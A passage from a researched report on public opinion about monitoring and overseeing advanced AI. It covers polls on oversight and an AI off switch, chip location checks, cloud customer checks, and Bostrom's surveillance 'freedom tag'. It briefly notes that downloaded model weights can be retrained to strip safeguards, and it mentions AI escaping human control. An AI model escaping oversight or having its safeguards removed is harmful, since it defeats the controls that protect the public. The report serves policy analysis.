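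Some of the same people also worked on several of the polls. James Fishkin, who invented Deliberative Polling and directs the Stanford lab, co-wrote the Norwegian study. The lab also worked with Meta, which makes AI chatbots, on a poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. According to Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab, participants viewed AI more positively afterwards. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in AI or in the method would be stronger evidence than another poll from the same group.

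### How long the changes last

The Norwegian participants answered the second survey on the day of the event, and the US experiment also measured opinion straight after the discussion. Neither result shows what people thought a month later, after returning to their usual news and to friends who had not had the same briefing. Bzdek quotes Fishkin, the method's inventor, as writing that deliberation can create voters who vote their sincere views "even after a considerable passage of time". His claim is about voting and would need separate evidence for AI.

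The Norwegian poll might find a smaller effect if it were repeated now, because fewer participants would be new to the subject. It took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, when most participants had little experience of AI. In the Meta poll, the shift towards a positive view was especially large among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. By late 2025, 87% of respondents to the Swiss survey had used an AI tool.

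### Mass monitoring to prevent an AI catastrophe

The Norwegian, Colorado, Swiss and UK exercises did not cover whether people would accept mass monitoring to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they offer no direct evidence of what the public would decide after deliberating about it. An exercise elsewhere may have covered this question.

The Deliberative Polls closest to AI monitoring were about consumer products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports on two polls, again with Meta, in which 300 people from the US and 250 from India discussed privacy and user controls for AI devices worn on the body. These devices are relevant to monitoring because they can record bystanders without their consent, but they belong to private individuals and are meant for convenience.

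People take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously enough to discuss it. In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% put preventing uncontrolled AI among their top two policy priorities. The assembly proposed auditing and limiting AI, but did not propose monitoring the people who might misuse it.

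The Norwegian results are a poor basis for predicting support for mass monitoring, because participants there were judging AI as an aid to officials handling individual cases. The US discussions of live facial recognition are a closer comparison, and they moved opinion in the opposite direction. But those discussions did not involve a catastrophic threat, which might persuade people to accept much more monitoring.

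Briefing a group on this question would also be unusually hard, because participants would have no track record from which to judge the probability of an AI catastrophe or the chance that monitoring would stop one. On other topics, they can check what a government bond would cost or ask how often parole software has been wrong. Experts disagree widely about both probabilities, so the choice of experts could easily decide the result. An organiser could give different groups different estimates of the danger and measure how much these affected acceptance of the monitoring.

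## Public support for human oversight of AI and who is trusted to do it

Surveys of people who have had no briefing or discussion also find large majorities in favour of human oversight of AI. Most of this evidence comes from the US. The same surveys find much less agreement about who should oversee it.

### The RAND survey

The survey by Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND covers both questions. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They found that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten, including 48% who gave it a ten. Respondents were asked about having systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability" monitored for safety and overseen by "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation.

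Few people object to a responsible entity, and each respondent could imagine the one they liked best. The 78% also includes some lukewarm support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows that another question in the survey used a 0-to-10 scale, on which a six is only one step above the midpoint. The 48% is more impressive, especially since only 37% gave a ten to the importance of the US leading the world in AI.

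The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose a type of organisation, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

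Operating a system is different from overseeing it. Many passengers trust an airline to fly the plane but want a public regulator to inspect it. Someone could likewise have answered "private firms" while wanting the government to check those firms' work. The answers are therefore better evidence of who people think should run advanced AI than of who they think should oversee it, although Sargent and colleagues present them as showing the latter. The researchers chose the wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance.

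### What "none of the above" could mean

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is plausible because the list did not include "don't know". But the answer literally means that the respondent trusts none of the organisations listed. Someone who thinks nobody should operate AI this powerful would also have had to choose it.

Their statistical analysis provides some evidence. It estimates how the odds of choosing each answer instead of "none of the above" change with a person's other views, allowing for age, sex and income. If the estimate is b, one more point on the scale multiplies those odds by e^b. The table shows these multipliers.

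| Answer chosen instead of "none of the above" | One more point for the importance of monitoring AI | One more point for the importance of US leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | × 1.23 | × 1.18 |
| US government | × 1.12 | × 1.26 |
| Public-private partnership | × 1.02 (not significant) | × 1.28 |
| Private firms | × 0.91 | × 1.19 |
| No oversight necessary | × 0.73 | × 1.31 |
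| Foreign government | × 0.69 | × 1.27 |

People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose every answer other than "none of the above", even a foreign government or no oversight at all. These answers have little in common, so many people who chose "none of the above" had probably not thought much about AI. But people who would rather nobody built such systems might also give US leadership a low score and reject every operator.

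A lack of opinion alone doesn't explain the results for monitoring as easily. Someone who rated the importance of monitoring at ten instead of five had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", but about 40% lower odds of choosing private firms. Caring about safety seems to have turned people against private firms, but the analysis can't show how many of them trusted a partnership instead and how many trusted nobody.

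Other surveys support both interpretations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports a survey of 1,330 people in the US in February and March 2026 that did offer "not sure" as an answer. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes an older American survey in which people who gave non-answers such as "none of the above" to a different question about AI tended to be inattentive.

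However, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Americans' own use of AI was the only item on its list that more people trusted than distrusted. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that only 43% of respondents were confident that the government and technology companies could work together to regulate AI effectively, although a public-private partnership was one of the more popular choices in the RAND survey.

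The people who chose "none of the above" were therefore probably a mixture of the undecided and the distrustful. The undecided might accept an overseer once they heard more about it, while the distrustful would need a reason to change their minds. A "don't know" option would have largely separated the two groups.

### Companies, governments and independent experts

Most US adults distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot.

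*AI Governance*, a survey report by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, seems to contradict this. It found that 61% trusted technology companies to put guardrails on AI, compared with 71% for independent experts, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Some of the difference probably comes from the question. People may think that technology companies know how to make AI safe without trusting the executives in charge. "Technology companies" also covers many firms that people like and use every day. Gallup reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, so Fathom's 61% is a poor measure of how far the public would let companies oversee themselves.

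Fathom wants outside experts to have a greater role in overseeing AI, so the high score for experts suits its argument. The finding is still believable, because the UK citizens' juries also asked for independent review. But experts need legal power to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. If a government that people distrust appoints the experts and can dismiss them, the public may soon stop seeing them as independent.

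When pollsters ask people to pick a single overseer for AI, the result depends on the options they offer. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to. Opinion was much more divided in a Fox News poll of US voters that offered more options: 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the same poll, 8 in 10 wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, so people who agree on the need for caution can still disagree about who should enforce it.

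People's trust in their own governments to regulate AI differs greatly between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that this trust is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe.

Support for regulation itself varies less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the conjoint experiment mentioned earlier, surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Average support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. Respondents then compared proposals that differed in aim, in who would write the rules and in whether the rules would be national or international.

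The aim of a proposal mattered most, with people choosing proposals to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. They chose government rules only about 3 points more often than rules written by technology firms. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The American preference for government over industry may therefore not extend to countries where people have less confidence in the state's ability to regulate.

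### What people fear AI will be used for

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans, and 33% about autonomous agents. Even so, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could themselves threaten human survival.

If the main danger is a person using AI to design a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, inspecting the model may not be enough. Someone may also have to find out who is using it and for what. Fear of misuse therefore supports monitoring people more than it supports a scheme that only inspects AI systems.

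But the people who run the monitoring could also misuse it. A government agency that can search every customer's conversations with AI systems for signs of a planned attack could use the same search to find a minister's critics or an officer's former partner. Some police officers have used licence-plate readers to stalk people. Anyone who fears what humans do with AI has reason to worry about giving such an agency more of it, particularly if nobody checks the agency's searches.

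Quinnipiac did not specify which humans it was asking about. Respondents may have been thinking of terrorists, a foreign army or companies whose leaders they distrust. Fear of terrorists would be a reason to give the authorities more power to monitor, while fear of governments would be a reason to limit that power. The 52% therefore can't be counted as support for or opposition to monitoring AI users. A follow-up question asking whom respondents had in mind would be useful.

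### Support when people hear the other side

In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI. The pollsters had not given respondents any argument against guardrails. Two sets of surveys by other organisations went further.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on its June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from opt-in online panels. The institute describes its work as independent research, but it also advocates stricter regulation of advanced AI. On most of the policy questions, respondents had to choose between two positions or answer "not sure". The table shows some of the results.

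| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

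The institute emphasises that respondents preferred oversight in every comparison, and the margins were wide. But the 78% figure is partly due to how the choice was worded. The mandatory standards option mentioned stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative had no rules for companies and left users responsible for anything illegal. Many people who want moderate, voluntary rules would have to choose mandatory standards in that comparison. When the alternative was voluntary review, support for a requirement was 13 points lower.

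Answers to the institute's questions on data centres depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the only other choice was a local data centre with no special rules for AI, 57% chose a ban. When the other choice was a data centre with guardrails, 38% chose the same ban. As in a conjoint experiment, the percentage choosing a policy does not measure support for that policy on its own.

The institute's most popular proposal was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% in favour and 6% against. People were asked whether they agreed with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks and did not specify how the switch would work. One approach, according to the institute's report, would be to control access to the specialised chips that AI needs. A respondent who imagined a button in a company's server room was agreeing to something quite different, so polls about tracking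 chips would be a better guide to opinion on that approach.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does more to present the other side. Respondents read a briefing and judge arguments for and against a proposal before giving a final opinion. Experts from both sides check the material beforehand. Respondents do this alone online, so they get some of the information a Deliberative Poll provides but cannot discuss it or question anyone.

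The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 for *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the summer of 2025, it asked 1,202 adults about many of the same proposals for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three of the proposals concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job. Under these proposals, the government would test the systems before use, audit them afterwards and have the power to demand information about how a company had trained them.

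In 2025, between 77% and 84% of respondents found the arguments for regulating these systems convincing. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, so at least 36% were convinced by both arguments in any opposing pair. The final support of 74% to 79% therefore included many people who saw some merit in the arguments against regulation, which makes it more credible than quick agreement with a question about "guardrails".

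The briefing may still have increased support for regulation. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) questionnaire told respondents that AI programs had already broken regulations, given wrong information and treated some groups unfairly. These claims are accurate, but someone who reads about such failures immediately before a proposal to test AI is likely to see why testing would be useful. The surveys had no unbriefed control group, so they can't show how much the briefing changed opinion.

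Total support hardly changed between the two surveys, but the parties moved in opposite directions:

| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 and 2025 | Democrats, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 76% → 84% | 88% → 81% |
| Government audits of AI in use | 74% → 82% | 82% → 78% |
| Disclosure of training information | 67% → 77% | 81% → 76% |

Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in the meantime. People probably judge a power partly by who would use it, and Democrats had become warier of a government run by Trump while Republicans had become more comfortable with one. The sample also changed from registered voters to all adults, but that is unlikely to have pushed the two parties in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026 Democrats were also more doubtful than Republicans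 about the government's ability to regulate AI.

Distrust of the government seems to make people warier of particular government powers without much reducing their general demand for oversight. At least three-quarters of each party still supported all three proposals in 2025. In the seven-country study, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to think that AI needed regulation, though that question did not name a regulator.

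### International oversight

AI companies can move between countries, which is one reason for having an international overseer. In the 2024 Maryland survey, 77% supported an international agency that would set standards for large-scale AI and inspect whether developers met them. This proposal is stronger than most oversight proposals in polls because it lets the agency inspect developers. Respondents had read arguments against it before answering, and many were convinced that international agencies might abuse their power.

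Other American surveys found much less support. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% favoured coordinating with allies on standards. In Fathom's survey, 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks), while 41% wanted the US to keep full control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that in another Fathom question, 47% supported international cooperation, but support fell to 34% when cooperation required the US to give up some control.

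The drop to 34% suggests that the Maryland figure would have been lower if respondents had thought of the agency as having power over their own country. An agency that can inspect foreign laboratories must normally be able to inspect American ones too. RAND's respondents might also have been less supportive of a multinational partnership if the question had explained that the US could be outvoted. Sargent and colleagues found that people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not significantly more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

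### Why support is so broad

Oversight of AI is popular partly because most people expect someone else to bear the cost. An AI company must pay for tests, hire staff to deal with inspectors and perhaps delay a product. It may pass some of this cost on to customers through higher prices or fewer features, but survey questions seldom mention this. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many may welcome the burden on those companies.

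The questions also don't name any people who would be watched. RAND asked about monitoring "AI systems", and Quinnipiac asked about standards for companies. YouGov's poll on online monitoring did name groups of people, and few respondents accepted monitoring of US citizens in general. If RAND had asked about monitoring the people who use the most capable AI systems, respondents would have had to consider whether that included them.

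Many survey questions include an "even if" condition. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% in a Gallup survey would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first.

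Most respondents, though, would not mind slower development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a national poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Someone who wants AI to slow down can support safety standards that delay it for both the safety and the delay. The condition that standards would slow development is therefore a real test of support only for people who want AI to advance quickly.

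Losing the technological lead to China would be a more serious drawback for many Americans. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters still chose regulation when asked to weigh it against that risk. Fathom found that agreement weakened when a question set oversight against American control. The two results are compatible, because a voter may accept some risk of falling behind while refusing to let other countries decide how the US develops AI.

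### Attempts to put a price on oversight

A Fathom survey comes closest to an experiment on whether people still support oversight when told its downsides. In January and February 2026, it asked 2,036 people to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, and then to rate principles presented with a downside. It paired accountability with liability risks for companies, and verification with slower innovation. Support barely changed, as 87% still considered accountability important and 86% still considered trust and verification important.

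This is evidence that people still support the principles when costs are mentioned, but the test was fairly weak. The liability would fall on companies, and many people want innovation to slow down anyway. Respondents had also just rated the principles without the costs, so some may have repeated their answers to be consistent. Showing each version to a different random group would have avoided that problem. Axios reports that some versions mentioned higher costs for taxpayers, the closest any came to a cost that respondents would bear themselves, but neither Axios nor Fathom's summary gives a separate result for them.

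Another approach is to compare people who would lose more from a slowdown with people who would lose less. If support depended on others paying, heavy users of AI should be less keen on restrictions. The evidence is mixed:

- Just Capital, a non-profit that studies corporate behaviour, found that 78% of daily AI users supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of all Americans.
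- Fathom found that the heaviest users were consistently the most willing to give up oversight for speed.
- In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who did not use it.

Even in the Annenberg survey, a clear majority of heavy users wanted more regulation, so support can't come only from people who would lose nothing by it. But daily users may also expect to gain from a slowdown. In Just Capital's survey, 72% of them said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. In a pause, they would also keep the models they already had and lose only future improvements, whose value is hard to judge.

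A better experiment would tell respondents exactly what they would have to give up for oversight. Researchers could randomly tell some people that independent inspections would add $2 a month to the price of an AI subscription and others that they would add $20, then compare support. They could tell a third group that the price would stay the same but the provider would have to verify their identity and keep a record of what they used the system for.

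## Who would be watched under proposals to control advanced AI

Proposals to control advanced AI would involve monitoring at four levels: the chips, the data centres that house them, the customers who rent them and, at the extreme, everyone. Each successive level covers more people and collects more information about them.

| What is monitored | Data collected | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rough location, signs of tampering | Chip company, exporter and government |
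| Data centres | Owner, number of chips, electricity use, large training runs | National regulator or international inspectors |
| Cloud customers | Identity, home country, amount of computing rented | Cloud company, and possibly the chip company and government |
| Everyone | Video and sound from daily life | Software, then officials when it flags something |

### Chips

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them in other countries and ship them on. A location check could expose this. In a typical design, a server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

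maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away by cable and can't be in China. Because a smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, a fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is. A slow reply may only mean a poor connection.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has software for checking where chips are, called Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips and combines communication delays with technical data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about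 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

A government learns very little about any individual from these checks, because the chips sit in companies' data centres. The checks also can't show who is using a chip or for what. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the checks will find every chip where it should be. A chip that smugglers never connect to the internet won't reply, so officials would have to treat missing replies as suspicious, even though ordinary breakdowns also cause them.

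The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying that exported chips have not been illegally diverted. The department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of location checks. If a check could not confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands, this would have to be reported to the department, along with any evidence of tampering.

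Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a buyer who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The deadlines are also long, so stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. The most important clause for privacy is optional and would let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The end user would normally be a company, but the scheme would then record who has the hardware as well as track the hardware itself.

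By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. In July, lawmakers had moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and the Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act, but Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, that tracking was technically feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America. On 3 December, Politico reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval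 needed to attach them. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports what seems to be the only poll on chip monitoring. In June 2026, 60% of 1,023 likely US voters supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it. Support was 68% among Republicans, 57% among Democrats and 54% among independents.

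According to the institute's summary, the bill would make exporters add security checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users. The summary does not mention location tracking, and the people under suspicion are smugglers and foreign buyers. In the same poll, about two-thirds thought keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries should come before faster innovation. The 60% is therefore good evidence of support for stopping smuggling, but little evidence of how people view monitoring that would reach American customers.

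### Data centres

A government that wanted to know who was training powerful AI could require large data centres to register. Operators would declare the owner, the location, the number of chips and perhaps every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could compare these declarations with chip sales and electricity use. A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide because it needs a large power supply and gives off nearly all of that power as heat.

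Registration could reveal an undeclared site or a missing batch of chips. It would not detect a developer who split training across several sites that were each too small to register, or show what people did with a model after training. The operators and their staff would be watched most directly, although inspectors might need customers' records to find out who had ordered a particular run.

An international treaty would need more than national registers, because a government could falsify its own. Suppose the US and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would want inspectors to count the other's chips, visit at short notice and confirm what the chips had been used for. Confirming their use is the hardest task, because the same chips can train a weapons model or a translation model, whereas highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses. Inspectors would have to see some of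 the work itself to tell which model was being trained, and companies and armies would want to keep that work secret.

Rehman suggests the Chip Security Act's optional register could later help verify a treaty. The register would be a useful start, but it would list only chips exported from the US, not those in American data centres or those China makes for itself.

The closest polling is the University of Maryland's 2024 survey, in which 77% of US voters supported an international agency that could inspect AI developers. The proposal did not mention foreign inspectors seeing American customers' records.

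### Cloud customers

Know-your-customer checks would require cloud companies to verify and record who rents their chips, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The companies would collect each customer's name, ownership, home country and amount of computing used. These records could reveal an openly Chinese company renting chips abroad, which a check of the chips' location can't.

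In November 2026, the US moved in this direction with a rule on remote access to chips. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), data centres outside the US need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027. In the US export rules, a chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

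A data centre's operator has to find out where its customers have their headquarters to determine whether it needs a licence. In practice, it must therefore check all its large customers, including those with no connection to China. Someone carefully evading the rules would rent through a front company in Singapore, so the operator would have to find out who owned each customer as well as checking its name and address.

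On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. It also plans to apply the remote-access rule to servers worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement.

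Faisal also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before allocating them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The company may want these lists for commercial reasons, since it has more demand than it can meet. A customer who gave its name to a cloud company for billing might not expect the chip supplier to receive it. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a new recipient is enough to make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable.

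Customer checks show who is renting chips and how many, but not what the chips are used for. A biology company and a group designing a pathogen could place identical orders. To tell them apart, a cloud company would have to examine the work, as chatbot companies already do with conversations. No pollster seems to have asked the public about know-your-customer checks for computing, even though, of the four levels, they are the first that ordinary businesses and researchers would notice.

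### Why monitoring might move from chips to people

Chips and data centres are convenient to monitor because training the most capable models takes so many of them. That advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, and a model needed N chips today, the number needed to train an equally good one in the same time t months from now would be

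N × 2^(−t/8)

A model that takes 16,000 chips today would take 2,000 in two years and 250 in four. The halving time is uncertain and could be as short as five months or as long as 14. At 14 months, the model would still need about 1,500 chips after four years. Faster and cheaper chips would reduce these numbers further.

A government that registered only sites with at least 10,000 chips would catch the first company to build a dangerous model but miss later ones using fewer chips. It could lower the threshold every year, but each reduction would cover more universities, film studios and small companies that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

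Freely downloadable models weaken monitoring more abruptly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it, which takes far fewer chips than training it. A user with a private copy has no account or messages for a company to check, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Detecting misuse would then require watching the user or their computer.

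Watching people is not inevitable. The most capable new models will probably still need very large data centres, so monitoring those sites could give governments a few years' warning before a new ability became cheap. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences, or could stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. They could also monitor sales of DNA and laboratory equipment, which someone who uses AI to design a virus still has to obtain. Far fewer companies sell these than own computers.

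### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for watching everyone is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it.

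Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and he thinks many cities would have been destroyed. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

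The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

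- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

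Bostrom then considers possible responses to a weapon that anyone could make. Censorship would at best delay the weapon's spread, because other people would rediscover the idea. Controlling the materials would fail if they were as common as glass. The threat of punishment would not deter someone willing to die. The remaining option is policing effective enough to stop attacks during preparation, along with global governance strong enough to make every state adopt it.

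The argument for watching every citizen applies if AI lets a small group kill millions with things that are easy to obtain. But Bostrom also describes a danger in which powerful states or developers have strong incentives to do something destructive, such as launching an unsafe AI because a rival might launch one first. Watching every citizen would do little to stop a government or leading company from causing such a disaster, and inspecting data centres would be far more relevant.

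### The "freedom tag"

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing could involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People can take off the tag only in places covered by other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them, and both software and people check the officers for abuse.

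This monitoring would detect someone assembling a bomb in a kitchen if the software could recognise what they were doing. It would be much less reliable against a new weapon whose preparation looked like ordinary chemistry, or against someone who planned an attack without speaking or writing.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. He thinks falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing might soon make that possible. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day.

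Bostrom does not recommend building this. He leaves the hypothesis open, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, to be weighed against other reasons that he does not assess. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and tightening know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers.

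Despite those cautions, he thinks narrow measures would protect against only some dangers, and that general protection might be worth a higher risk of totalitarianism. He considers building a full system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take years to build and a black ball might give only days of warning.

He also expects that after easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and probably wide support for the freedom tag. He thinks the will to act might never appear without such clear evidence of danger.

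The pandemic surveys partly support him. In spring 2020, more than 60% of people in the UK accepted phone tracking that nobody could opt out of. But support for emergency measures later faded, and a black ball would stay dangerous permanently. Nobody seems to have polled the public on a system like the freedom tag. In YouGov's poll, only 24% of Americans accepted government monitoring of US citizens online, but YouGov did not mention any catastrophe the monitoring might prevent.

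### Whether enough people want a catastrophe

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do also need the skill and means. Most terrorists have political aims that mass extinction would defeat, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them or address their grievances. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less competent. It already seems possible to do much more damage than anyone has done. This suggests that causing a catastrophe is harder than it looks, that would-be attackers are incompetent, or that existing policing works better than people think.

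Bostrom replies that even a tiny number of people could be enough. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Civilisation would not survive if each of them could destroy a city.

Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of potential attackers would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, a hundred or a hundred thousand. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers is a change of only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step. The probability of devastation then falls by about 10 percentage points if the range covers three steps, and by about 5 if it covers six. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

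This is a good answer for a weapon that anyone could use, but a weaker one if only a few thousand specialists could use it, at least at first. Bostrom accepts that screening laboratory staff could then make a real difference. Such screening would cover a few thousand people rather than everyone. The past record can't settle the matter, because the hypothesis concerns technologies that do not exist yet.

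### Whether surveillance would enable tyranny

A government that could see everything its citizens did could find critics, prevent strikes and stay in power indefinitely. People who wanted to do harm would also have a reason to seek jobs in the monitoring agency. Even under a well-meaning government, people might avoid unusual ideas if they thought everything they said was being recorded. Bostrom acknowledges most of these dangers and calls a system that is built but not yet fully used "turnkey totalitarianism".

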